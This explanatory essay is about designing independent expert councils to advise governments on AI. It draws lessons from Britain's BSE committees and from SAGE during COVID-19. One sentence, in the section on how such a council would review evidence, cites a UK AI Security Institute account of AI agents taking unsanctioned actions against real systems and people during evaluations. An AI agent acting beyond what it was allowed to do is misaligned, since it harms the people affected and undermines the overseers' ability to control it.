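# Independent national expert bodies for AI governance, and what earlier scientific and medical advisory bodies teach about their design

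## What an independent expert body is and what is proposed for AI

An independent expert body is a group of people appointed for their expertise who advise government in their own name and take instructions from neither government nor industry. Many countries have such bodies for medicines, food safety and epidemics. For about a decade, researchers and campaigners have called for a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI), a standing national council of computer scientists, lawyers, policy specialists and social scientists that would advise ministers and help shape the rules. Under one Dutch proposal, the cabinet would set up a council of AI experts from research and practice to advise on both political and technical questions.

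These proposals stem from a concern that governments do not know enough about AI to govern it. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) noted that the US Department of Transportation had to call in NASA to help investigate Toyota's control systems after drivers reported that their cars were accelerating by themselves. Federal expertise was spread thinly across many agencies, and there was too little of it overall. Brundage and Bryson therefore backed a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, which broadened an idea that the legal scholar Ryan Calo had proposed for robotics in 2014. Because industry paid AI specialists far more than government did, they also wanted legislation that would let agencies hire quickly and at competitive salaries.

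Five years later, while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Stix (2021) set out a blueprint for new public institutions on AI in *Foundations for the future*, sorting them by purpose. A coordinator aligns the work of others, an analyser maps the field and finds the gaps, a developer writes proposals to fill them, and an investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules. The councils now under discussion would be analysers that also do a good deal of a developer's work. Stix thought a developer would need a mandate (the written statement of what a body may advise on, for whom, and with what rights) that outlasts elections. As a warning, she cited several governments' attempts to add commissioners for future generations, most of which failed after a short time. She also thought the early choices would matter most, because institutions are hard to change once they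 exist and governments in a hurry use whatever is already in place.

### Neighbouring institutions

A regulator is a public authority that can make or enforce binding rules, whereas an expert body can only try to persuade the regulator or the minister above it.

An AI safety institute is a government unit that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, and it usually answers to a ministry. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, came out in favour of one in September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). Such an institute would give the Netherlands people who can test models, but they would not necessarily be free to say in public that the cabinet has misread the results.

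Parliamentary committees consist of elected politicians, who may question ministers and experts but represent their parties. In a forum of interest groups, representatives of companies, unions and consumer organisations negotiate a compromise. This can be useful, but a minister learns from it what the groups will accept, not what the evidence supports.

### One question, from request to reply

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), and ministers must decide whether it needs more safeguards than the company has planned. Governments are moving towards decisions of this kind. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Someone would have to interpret the results of these tests.

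The European Commission has an expert body with a published procedure, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* lists the steps as start, scoping, knowledge-gathering, drafting and feedback, and delivery. A national AI council could work in much the same way.

The case starts when a minister requests advice or the council decides to take it up itself. Advice given without a government request is called own-initiative advice, and the right to give it matters most when a minister would rather not ask. The secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare meetings, gather evidence and draft texts, then turns the worry into a question that evidence can answer. For example, it might replace the unworkable question "Is this model dangerous?" with "Could this model give a novice real help with a biological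 weapon, and would the company's filters stop that?" Stix pointed out that whoever frames the question can narrow the answer, even unintentionally, so it matters whether the ministry or the council decides the final wording.

The council then reviews the evidence, which includes tests by the company and a safety institute, and work by outside researchers. Some of it will be alarming and hard to interpret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 account from the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen occasions, over ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. An engineer on the council can judge whether the same would happen outside the test. A lawyer knows who would be liable, and a social scientist may know how people will actually use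 the product.

If nine of twelve council members want the release held back until the filters improve, and three think the evidence is too weak, the council can publish the majority view with a signed dissent or soften the text until all twelve will sign. The softened text is more comfortable for everyone, but it is less useful to the minister, who can't tell from it that the experts disagree or what they disagree about.

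The expert body then publishes its advice, perhaps keeping details that would help an attacker in a confidential annex. Under a duty to reply, the government must then answer in public and give reasons when it does not follow the advice. A minister may still allow the model's release as planned, for economic or diplomatic reasons outside the experts' competence, but must say so publicly.

The European group's actual output on AI is more general than this. In November 2026, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers declared that lower-risk uses may move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Few would dispute that principle, but saying which category a named model belongs to, a few weeks before its launch, is harder and more open to criticism.

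### Advisers who make policy

The council in the example stops reporting science somewhere between the test results and the word "needs", because no test score settles how much risk a country should accept. Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, has worked on this point for much of her career. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studied the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies, beginning with failures such as the toxic waste at Love Canal. It described advisers as a fifth branch of government, and its subtitle calls them policymakers. *Expertise and Regulatory Science* later summed up Jasanoff's argument that advisers and officials draw the border between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than having it fixed beforehand.

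Her standard for good advice, the "serviceable truth", follows from that. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) repeats the earlier book's definition, in which such a truth passes scientific tests, supports a reasoned decision, and assures people at risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty". The last condition matters for frontier models because nobody can prove before release that such a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

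If advisers make policy, they should know when they are doing it. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in the decision. A science arbiter answers factual questions from the decision-maker, such as whether the filters work. An issue advocate argues for one course, such as a delay. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the options (release, staged release, release with monitoring, refusal) and the consequences of each, and leaves the choice to the politicians. Pielke was particularly worried about advocates who pose as arbiters and present their own preference as what the science requires.

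The broker's role looks like the best fit for a council that has to keep the trust of successive governments, but somebody must still decide which options deserve a place on the list. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* makes the more general argument that democracies expect advice to be both useful and neutral on moral and political values, and that these two expectations partly conflict.

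The standard test for whether decision-makers will listen to an expert body comes from environmental research. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information influenced decisions when its users saw it as salient (relevant to a choice they faced, and on time), credible (technically sound, from a source they trusted) and legitimate (the product of a fair process that took their concerns into account). Information must meet a minimum standard on each quality, and strength in two does not make up for a lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The UN's climate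 panel took great care over credibility in its early years, but developing countries still complained that too few of their scientists took part.

Improving one of the three qualities can weaken another. Involving ministers in the drafting makes the advice more relevant but also makes it look political, while excluding them makes it more credible but less relevant to the decision. Wider membership can make the process fairer but the question less clear. Each audience also judges the qualities for itself, so the test is better at explaining failures than predicting them. The 2003 journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, claims only that efforts which manage all three together are more likely to work. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* nonetheless used the test, with "quality" and "relevance" for the first two terms, to study how the design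 of health committees affects their advice.

### The design choices

Nine choices account for most of the differences between expert bodies. A statutory body, in the first row, is one created by an act of parliament.

| Choice | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Is it a statutory body, which a minister cannot abolish alone, or does it exist at a minister's pleasure? |
| Appointment and dismissal | Who picks the members, for how long, and can a minister remove one over unwelcome advice? |
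| Range of disciplines | Which fields have seats, and which can only send in evidence? |
| Industry ties | Which ties must members declare, and which rule them out? |
| Access to information | Does the body see public material, whatever companies volunteer, or whatever it demands? |
| Right to publish | Can it publish when it likes, dissents included, without permission? |
| Staff and money | Does it have its own secretariat and budget, or borrow both from the ministry it advises? |
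| Duty to reply | Must government answer in public, by when, and with reasons? |
| End date | When does the mandate run out, and who decides on renewal? |

Access to information matters a great deal in AI because companies hold so many of the facts. Stix distinguished sharply between an investigator who depends on the goodwill of the organisation under study and one with the legal power to demand internal documents. She also wanted public institutions to have their own computing power and testing facilities, because otherwise companies become the only source of information on what the technology can do and can shape the rules to suit themselves.

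She also held that no single discipline is enough for the job, which complicates the question of industry ties. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually money or employment, that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Strictly banning people with such ties shrinks the pool of experts where knowledge is scarcest, but a loose rule makes the body less legitimate.

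A duty to reply to a council leaves the decision with ministers and only prevents them from staying silent. An obligation to give reasons had a similar effect in American environmental law. Jasanoff recounts how the Supreme Court, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal of a petition to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court did not order the agency to regulate, but held that a refusal needs reasons that fit the statute, and that if the science was too uncertain for a judgement, the agency had to say so.

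### From advice to rule-making

Expert bodies differ in how much legal force their advice has. The weakest form is advice that the government may ignore without responding. Advice has slightly more force if the government must reply to it, and more still if the law attaches consequences to it. In some countries, for example, a vaccine committee's recommendation obliges the state or insurers to pay for the vaccine. Experts have the most legal force when they write binding rules, but their body is then a regulator.

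An advisory body can be influential without binding powers. Britain's SAGE, the government's scientific group for emergencies, had no power to give orders during COVID-19, but few advisers anywhere had more influence. Stix expected influence to create a problem, because the more likely a body's advice is to become policy, the more its political and financial independence comes into question.

Most public institutions that deal with AI sit low on the scale. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI models in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The term comes from the AI Act and covers models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, though this percentage gives a sweeping duty the same weight as a minor one. Almost every body responsible for evaluating models lacked the power to act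 on its findings, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) of the University of Leeds note that police can measure the error rate of a face-matching tool, but that there is no agreed standard of correctness for the free text a general-purpose model produces when it summarises witness statements or sorts incoming reports. An officer who wants to check a summary properly has to redo the work. They call for a pause on operational police use of such models, and for an independent body with regulatory authority that would gather the missing evidence and decide when there is enough of it.

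The body would pool expertise that no single police force could assemble. It would be independent of vendors, police and government, because each has its own reasons to want approval. It could authorise particular uses, require a new evaluation when a model changes, and suspend an authorisation. Because no other institution would be able to evaluate the models, it would also have to publish its methods and findings in enough detail for others to check them. Relins and Birks concede that no jurisdiction has a body with all these features.

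With those powers, the body would be a regulator run by experts, and advice would be a minor part of its work. But Relins and Birks's argument for it also bears on councils that only advise. They object to "expert evaluation" as a safeguard, arguing that experts have no agreed criteria, established methods or body of findings to draw on for general-purpose models. Their proposed body would avoid this problem because the pause would hold back deployment while it did the research. An advisory council could not delay deployment in this way, so when a minister asked about a model due next month, it would have to answer using existing methods.

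## The British committees on mad cow disease, 1988 to 1996

In 1988 British ministers asked four scientists whether people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, from cattle. No existing method could answer that question. The fatal brain disease was new, and it spread through the British herd in feed made from the remains of other cattle. It incubates for years, and no test could detect it in live cattle that still looked healthy, so farmers were sending infected animals to slaughter and people were eating them.

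If bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, could pass to humans, the first patients might fall ill many years after eating infected meat, so it was dangerous to wait for proof. But any official hint that beef might kill would badly damage a large industry with valuable exports. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. Government vets identified BSE in November 1986, but the ministry did not consult the Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior doctor, until March 1988. The BSE Inquiry (2000), a public inquiry chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, later examined the government's handling of the disease up to 20 March 1996.

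### The Southwood Working Party

The agriculture and health departments set up a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford. Its task was to advise on the implications of BSE and "matters relevant thereto", according to *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. That wording left the members to work out how far into policy they should go.

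The other three members were W. B. Martin, a former director of an animal disease institute in Edinburgh, the virologist Anthony Epstein, and Sir John Walton, a neurologist who was president of the General Medical Council. All were distinguished, but none had specialised in the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, the family of diseases that includes BSE, scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in humans. They consulted the few people who had. No member came from the slaughter or feed trades, although much of the danger turned out to depend on what happened in abattoirs and feed mills.

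The group had no staff of its own, and its two secretaries came from the two departments it was advising. Southwood told the Inquiry that before work began, the agriculture ministry's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported that Andrews disputed this and said no record could be read that way. Even by Southwood's account, Andrews had not given an order, but he headed a department that would have to pay for what the group recommended.

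Ministers banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988, before the working party had made any recommendations on feed. On the working party's early advice, they also had cattle with visible symptoms slaughtered and destroyed. This kept obviously sick animals out of the food supply, but infected animals without symptoms still entered it.

Southwood's working party completed its *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (1989) on 3 February 1989. It concluded that the risk to humans appeared remote, that cattle would probably prove a "dead-end host", and that BSE was therefore most unlikely to affect human health. It also warned that if these assessments were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

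The conclusion depended on an analogy with scrapie. That disease had been in British sheep for more than 200 years, and nobody had found evidence that it infected people. If BSE was scrapie that had moved into cattle, people had little to fear from it. But the working party could not show that BSE came from scrapie, or that an agent which had just crossed into a new species would still be harmless to humans. The analogy was a reasonable guess in 1989, and the working party included its caveat because it knew it was guessing. The Inquiry later thought it more likely that BSE had a separate origin, perhaps in a single animal in the 1970s.

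### How ministers used the report

On 16 February 1989, thirteen days after the date on the report, a junior agriculture minister told the Commons there was no evidence that the disease could pass to humans. An opposition MP then asked when the report would come out (Hansard, 1989). The minister's statement was accurate, but hardly anyone had yet run the experiments that might have produced such evidence. MPs could not read the report's caveat because ministers controlled the date of publication.

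After the report was published, its caveat began to weaken in government statements. A written answer of 10 March, also in Hansard (1989), summarised the findings fairly and included the warning, but called the implications of a mistake "serious" rather than "extremely serious". On 13 June, the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, told MPs that the government had acted on all the recommendations. The Hansard (1989) entry for that day describes the risk as "remote" and a further precaution as a matter of "extreme prudence".

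Southwood's group had advised makers of baby food to avoid certain offal, without explaining why older children and adults could safely eat it. The government went further and banned the brain, spinal cord and some other organs of cattle from all human food. The ban took effect in England and Wales in November 1989, and it probably prevented more human infections than anything else ministers did. But because ministers had presented it as a precaution that went beyond what the science required, slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had little reason to think that a scrap of spinal cord left on a carcass could kill someone.

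### SEAC and the announcement of March 1996

The working party had also recommended a committee on research, which the virologist David Tyrrell chaired. In 1990 the government created a standing body with a broader role, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), and Tyrrell became its first chairman. Unlike Southwood's group, SEAC included specialists in this family of diseases.

In May 1990 news broke that a domestic cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy, which suggested that the agent could infect species that scrapie did not. The Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the new agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger on camera. SEAC also advised that the risk from eating beef was minute, but its judgement assumed that slaughterhouses were removing the banned organs.

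In 1995 government vets made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses and found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed inspection. SEAC then advised a ban on meat that machines stripped from the backbone, because it could contain such pieces. Ministers agreed, but they continued to reassure the public. In early December, after a well-known neuropathologist said he would no longer eat beefburgers, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was no conceivable risk. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2000), a journal commentary published soon after the Inquiry reported, accused the government of manipulating SEAC and wrongly giving expert committees a prominent public role in policy, citing the conduct of ministers and officials on 7 December 1995.

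Three months later the unit that monitored CJD reported ten patients, all under 42, with a previously unknown form of the disease. SEAC could not prove a link with BSE, but concluded that, in the absence of a credible alternative, the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Dorrell announced this to the Commons on 20 March 1996. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. By 2001 the new form of the disease, variant CJD, had killed more than 100 people in Britain.

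Throughout these years the government could say it followed expert advice. Kerr's *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will* (1998) notes that successive governments had accepted and acted on all of SEAC's advice. SEAC was therefore about as successful as a committee can be by the usual measure of an advisory body's influence, the share of its recommendations that ministers adopt. That measure does not cover what ministers had asked, how well the resulting rules were enforced, or what the public heard about them.

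### What the Inquiry found

Phillips sat on the BSE Inquiry with the former civil servant June Bridgeman and the pathologist Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, and they published their report in October 2000. The Inquiry found that the government had not lied. It concluded that ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote, and were so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they ran what amounted to a campaign of reassurance. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, the public felt betrayed.

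The Inquiry attributed part of the trouble to the questions the government put to its advisers. The government sometimes referred matters to outside experts that it could have settled faster and better itself, and it did not always make clear whether it wanted an estimate of the risk or a decision on what to do about it. The question "Is beef safe?" combines the two. In 1990 a scientist could answer yes, provided that abattoirs removed the dangerous organs, but the public heard only the yes, and many people took it to mean that BSE could not infect them. In the Commons debate in Hansard (2001), one speaker made the same complaint, saying that ministers and officials relied too much on committees for policy advice. On this account, the official line allowed no other view, and scientists who dissented were derided.

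A committee with such a loose brief will end up judging what is practicable. Southwood's group considered which precautions would be proportionate as well as the biological evidence, but it did not explain its reasoning. Officials therefore could not tell why it had recommended a precaution for babies but not for other people eating the same organs. The Inquiry thought that officials should have asked, and that the departments failed to review the report critically. Instead, they treated the absence of a recommendation as a finding that no precaution was necessary.

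SEAC faced a related problem in March 1996, when its members understood the disease but had no expertise in judging what shoppers would accept. Hours before the announcement, it advised that older cattle could still go into food if licensed plants removed the bones. Retailers and the farmers' union thought this would not restore confidence, and within two weeks ministers had banned all cattle over thirty months old from the food supply.

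The Inquiry concluded that people had lost sight of the Southwood report's caveat. For years ministers and officials cited the report as if it had established scientifically that the risk was remote, when it had offered a provisional opinion. Southwood took a similar view in Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. He wrote that scientists had to speak in likelihoods and caveats, and that the uncertainty permitted "a flexible administrative response and over-simplified reporting". He added that rigorous enforcement of the feed ban would have rid the herd of BSE before the first human case, and that enforcement was not the scientists' responsibility.

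Southwood thought the ministry had been too secretive and too soft on industry, whereas the Inquiry found no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers. The two views can be reconciled. A ministry that talks to farmers every week can come to see overreaction as the main danger without ever deciding to put farmers first, so an inquiry looking for a policy of bias would not find one.

### Openness and uncertainty

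The environment minister Michael Meacher estimated that nearly a quarter of the issues in the Inquiry's report concerned scientific advisory committees (Hansard, 2000). The Inquiry wanted departments to define a committee's role precisely at the outset. It thought a committee should normally set out the policy options and their implications and leave the choice to ministers, a role close to Pielke's "honest broker". If a committee applied a principle for managing risk, the Inquiry thought it should say which one. The Inquiry also wanted departments to keep enough in-house expertise to question the advice they received.

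It argued that government earns trust by being open, including about uncertainty. It said committees should publish their advice with the reasoning behind it, and should not soften an assessment for fear of alarming people. Officials should not play down a precaution because the risk is unproven, as had happened with the offal ban.

The line between assessing a risk and managing it is harder to draw than these recommendations suggest, as one would expect from Jasanoff's work. SEAC's members could not estimate the risk of eating beef without assuming how carefully slaughterhouse workers would remove the spinal cord. They could have stated that assumption and asked someone to check it. The Inquiry's rule on publishing the reasoning would have required them to state it, but not to have it checked.

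### The Food Standards Agency and its right to publish

The best-known reform, the Food Standards Agency, opened in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. Tony Blair had commissioned a plan for a food agency from the nutrition scientist Philip James while still in opposition, and Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in 1999. The agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry and answered to Parliament through health ministers. Its main legal purpose was to protect public health and the interests of consumers. It is a regulator as well as an adviser, and it draws on expert committees for much of its science.

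The act allows the agency to publish its advice to ministers, subject to limits such as data protection and a test that weighs confidentiality against the public interest. The working party of 1989, by contrast, had to wait for ministers to release its report. The agency's board also chose to meet in public. Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) records that when the agriculture minister presented the Phillips report to the Commons, he passed on the agency chairman's advice that the report called for no immediate new food safety measures. The chairman planned to discuss that advice at the next public meeting of the agency's review of BSE controls.

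A better test of the right came in July 2003, when the agency's board advised that testing older cattle for BSE could replace the thirty-month rule. Ministers accepted the advice in December 2004 and changed the rule in November 2005. During the wait, anyone could read the agency's recommendation and see that the government had not acted on it. But the advice was to relax a control and the industry welcomed it, so ministers had less reason to resent its publication than they would have had in 1989.

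It is hard to establish whether the legal right to publish itself made the difference. Baroness Dean, who reviewed the agency in 2005, found wide support for its openness and credited it with progress in rebuilding confidence. But her assessment covers everything the agency did in public, including board meetings, so it cannot isolate the effect of that right. The right also did not prevent ministers from limiting the agency in other ways. In 2010 they moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and much of food labelling to the environment department.

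Expert committees that stayed inside departments were given less binding rules. A government minister told the Lords in November 2000 that the Chief Scientific Adviser had issued stronger guidelines on scientific advice that July, along with proposals for a code of practice for advisory committees (Hansard 2000). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set up a working group to comment on the code and on the government's first response to the Phillips report. Neither the guidelines nor the code had the force of an act of parliament, and the committees' staff still came from the departments they advised. When an MP asked whether the Phillips report required a fully independent secretariat for the committee on genetically modified organisms, Meacher disputed that it did.

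Phillips set out the lessons at the Royal Society in April 2001. The summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) lists among them surveillance of animal diseases, open communication and care in the use of expert committees. Ferguson-Smith was less hopeful later that year. Just Food reported his warning that the sixteen-volume report, which had cost £26 million, could end up as a doorstop because people found it too long to read. He also said there was some evidence that one or two of the lessons had not been learned. In 2020 the government did not at first publish even the names of SAGE's members.

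## Britain's SAGE and its unofficial rival during COVID-19

The British government assembles the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) when a crisis raises scientific questions and stands it down afterwards, so it has no permanent members, and no act of parliament protects it. Its earlier emergencies had been short, but for COVID-19 it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and her second report covers the main decisions of the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast.

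### How SAGE works

COBR, the government's crisis committee, normally activates SAGE and receives its advice. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called an early, precautionary meeting for 22 January 2020. He chaired it and all later meetings. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, was co-chair because the emergency was medical.

The two men, who were senior officials rather than ministers, also chose the first participants, in consultation with a secretariat from the Government Office for Science. They tended to invite people they already knew, as Vallance later acknowledged. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, and that a wider group would have given more robust advice. Most participants received no pay for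 this work and kept their university jobs.

Subgroups did much of SAGE's scientific work. SPI-M-O, the modelling group, compared results from several universities before passing them to SAGE. SPI-B brought together psychologists and other behavioural scientists. NERVTAG, a health department committee on new respiratory viruses, stayed formally separate but took requests from SAGE. Another body, the JCVI, advised on who should get a vaccine. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said it had no links with the behavioural group at first. This mattered because epidemic models typically assumed that people's behaviour stayed constant unless a rule changed it.

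Requests for advice usually came from the Cabinet Office, but subgroups could also start their own work, and the modellers often did. A subgroup worked on each request, SAGE discussed the result, and the secretariat wrote minutes, which the co-chairs approved and circulated across government. Vallance and Whitty then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. Departments sent observers, who could listen and ask for clarification but not join the debate.

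SAGE's co-chairs did not tell its scientists what ministers had discussed, which protected them from political pressure but left them guessing how their work was used. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, complained that her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. She had a Scottish group set up, which advised her government unprompted on eight occasions. Scotland's chief medical officer, who was supposed to carry the group's advice to ministers, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020.

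### One agreed view

SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single view of the science, a practice that began after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic asked for a unified statement. Whitty described the aim as giving a central view, along with the range of opinion around it where that mattered. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), consensus did not require anyone to suppress dissent.

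Hallett found that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally graded how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on the modelling group, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended giving ministers a single view. He said a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which scientist to believe, and would then act on one person's judgement.

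Van-Tam's argument is a good reason not to hand a prime minister conflicting papers, but a much weaker reason not to add two sentences to the minutes recording who disagreed and why. Hallett thought the consensus method had worked and was worth a delay of at most two days, but she wanted future minutes to state the level of confidence, explain the uncertainties and offer a range of options.

### The missing economists

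The Treasury, not SAGE, was responsible for advising on the economic cost of the virus and the restrictions, but it had no ready-made model of a pandemic's effect on the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that nobody could meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown, because nobody knew how people would behave without one. Yet the Treasury never used the behavioural scientists on SPI-B.

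In September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing for the Chancellor called its economic effects catastrophic and advised him to "push back strongly". The briefing did not estimate the economic damage if infections kept rising. A month later Johnson was still asking, in capitals, for serious economic analysis. Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June but dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the expertise, a confidence Hallett judged misplaced.

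Once SAGE's papers were public, anyone could read the case for restrictions, while the economic advice against them stayed private. Readers could easily conclude that the government listened only to scientists.

### The advice of February and March 2020

All four governments knew early on that the virus could infect up to 80 per cent of the population in a reasonable worst case. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication day.

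On 2 March the modelling committee gave an assessment that implied more than 500,000 deaths, without stating the number, according to The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation. At a press conference the next day, Johnson joked that he was still shaking hands with everyone, and Whitty passed on the committee's broad conclusions. Ministers and anyone watching had therefore heard the warning, but SAGE had not recommended a lockdown.

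One modeller, Steven Riley of Imperial, was already arguing for something close to that. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) described his leaked paper of 9 March, apparently written for the modelling group. Riley urged the government to give up mitigation, which meant slowing the virus without trying to stop it, and to adopt intense controls such as a lockdown. The headline makes one scientist's paper sound like the advice of the whole system.

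The official advice moved more slowly. According to Pym's summary of the Inquiry's findings in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, containment had failed by 12 March, but the experts had not advised a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty had also not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. On 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously, according to its minutes, that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. By that day it was also clear there were several times as many cases as the scientists had thought.

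On 16 March SAGE considered a paper from Imperial on restrictions that could reduce deaths and pressure on hospitals. The Government Office for Science lists it as one of four papers that informed the modelling group's consensus, though it became famous as the model that changed the government's mind. SAGE called for more social distancing as soon as possible, and the government advised people the same day to avoid unnecessary contact. On 23 March the virus was still spreading faster than expected, and SAGE warned that only high compliance would bring cases within the health service's capacity (*Eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19*, 2020). Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown that evening.

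John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers, meanwhile, were waiting for scientific advice before they considered such measures. SAGE's one-way channel gave each side little chance to discover what the other was assuming. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists the government's failure to state clear objectives among the things that limited SAGE's usefulness.

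Hallett blamed the four governments for doing too little, too late, and praised SAGE for high-quality advice at extreme pace. But Paul Cairney, a political scientist at the University of Stirling, compared SAGE's minutes with ministers' decisions and argued in 2021 that the government had largely followed its advisers in early March. If so, much of the criticism of ministers for acting late also applies to the advice.

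### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's most widely reported finding was that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The estimate came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial.

Edward Knock, Ferguson and colleagues had published such a calculation in 2021. They fitted a model of infection in care homes and the wider community to English data on tests, hospital patients and deaths, and ran it again with the lockdown seven days earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The second figure had a wide 95 per cent interval, from 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 of the 48,600 deaths. Hallett gave only the central figure in her statement.

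In February 2026 Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News). People on both sides of the dispute had advised the government during the pandemic. Ferguson had sat on SAGE, and Heneghan was among the dissenting scientists whom Boris Johnson consulted in September 2020, before the second lockdown.

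Arithmetic supports the direction of the estimate. Infections in mid-March were doubling in less than a week, so a lockdown seven days earlier would have begun with fewer than half as many infections. The size of the effect is much less certain. Many people started staying at home after the advice of 16 March, and the model relies on assumptions about how they would have behaved under a different timetable. The count also stops on 1 July, so some of the people saved by an earlier lockdown might have died in the next wave, before they could get a vaccine.

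The criticism of the wording is fair too. Hallett complained that ministers and journalists treated scenarios, which answer "what if" questions, as forecasts of what would happen. The 23,000 figure also answers a "what if" question. Hallett's statement was careful to say that the evidence "suggests" it, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's short summary said that modelling "shows" there would have been that many fewer deaths.

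Even if the central estimate is right, it measures the harm caused by delay across the whole system. By 16 March, the date from which the Inquiry counts the lost week, SAGE had asked for stronger distancing but not for a compulsory stay-at-home order, so ministers did not spend that week overruling a recommendation to lock down.

### Secrecy in the spring of 2020

During these weeks nobody outside government could check the advice. SAGE's minutes of 23 March were marked not to be shared beyond the government and SAGE's participants. Vallance told the Inquiry that the established practice was to publish minutes only after a crisis had ended, and that ministers wanted confidentiality while they considered their options. The decision belonged to the Cabinet Office, and SAGE had no right to publish the minutes itself.

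In late April the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist working for Johnson, had attended SAGE meetings. Downing Street replied that they had come to listen and had sometimes asked questions, which may well be all they did. Officials from several departments also attended as observers, and Hallett thought their presence useful because they could report the debate behind the minutes. But because the minutes were secret, the public had to take Downing Street's word that political advisers had not influenced the scientists.

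After Vallance pushed for publication, the government gave way in stages. It released a first batch of papers on 20 March and a second ten days later. On 4 May it named the participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published the minutes of every meeting so far. After that, minutes normally appeared within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or national security was at stake.

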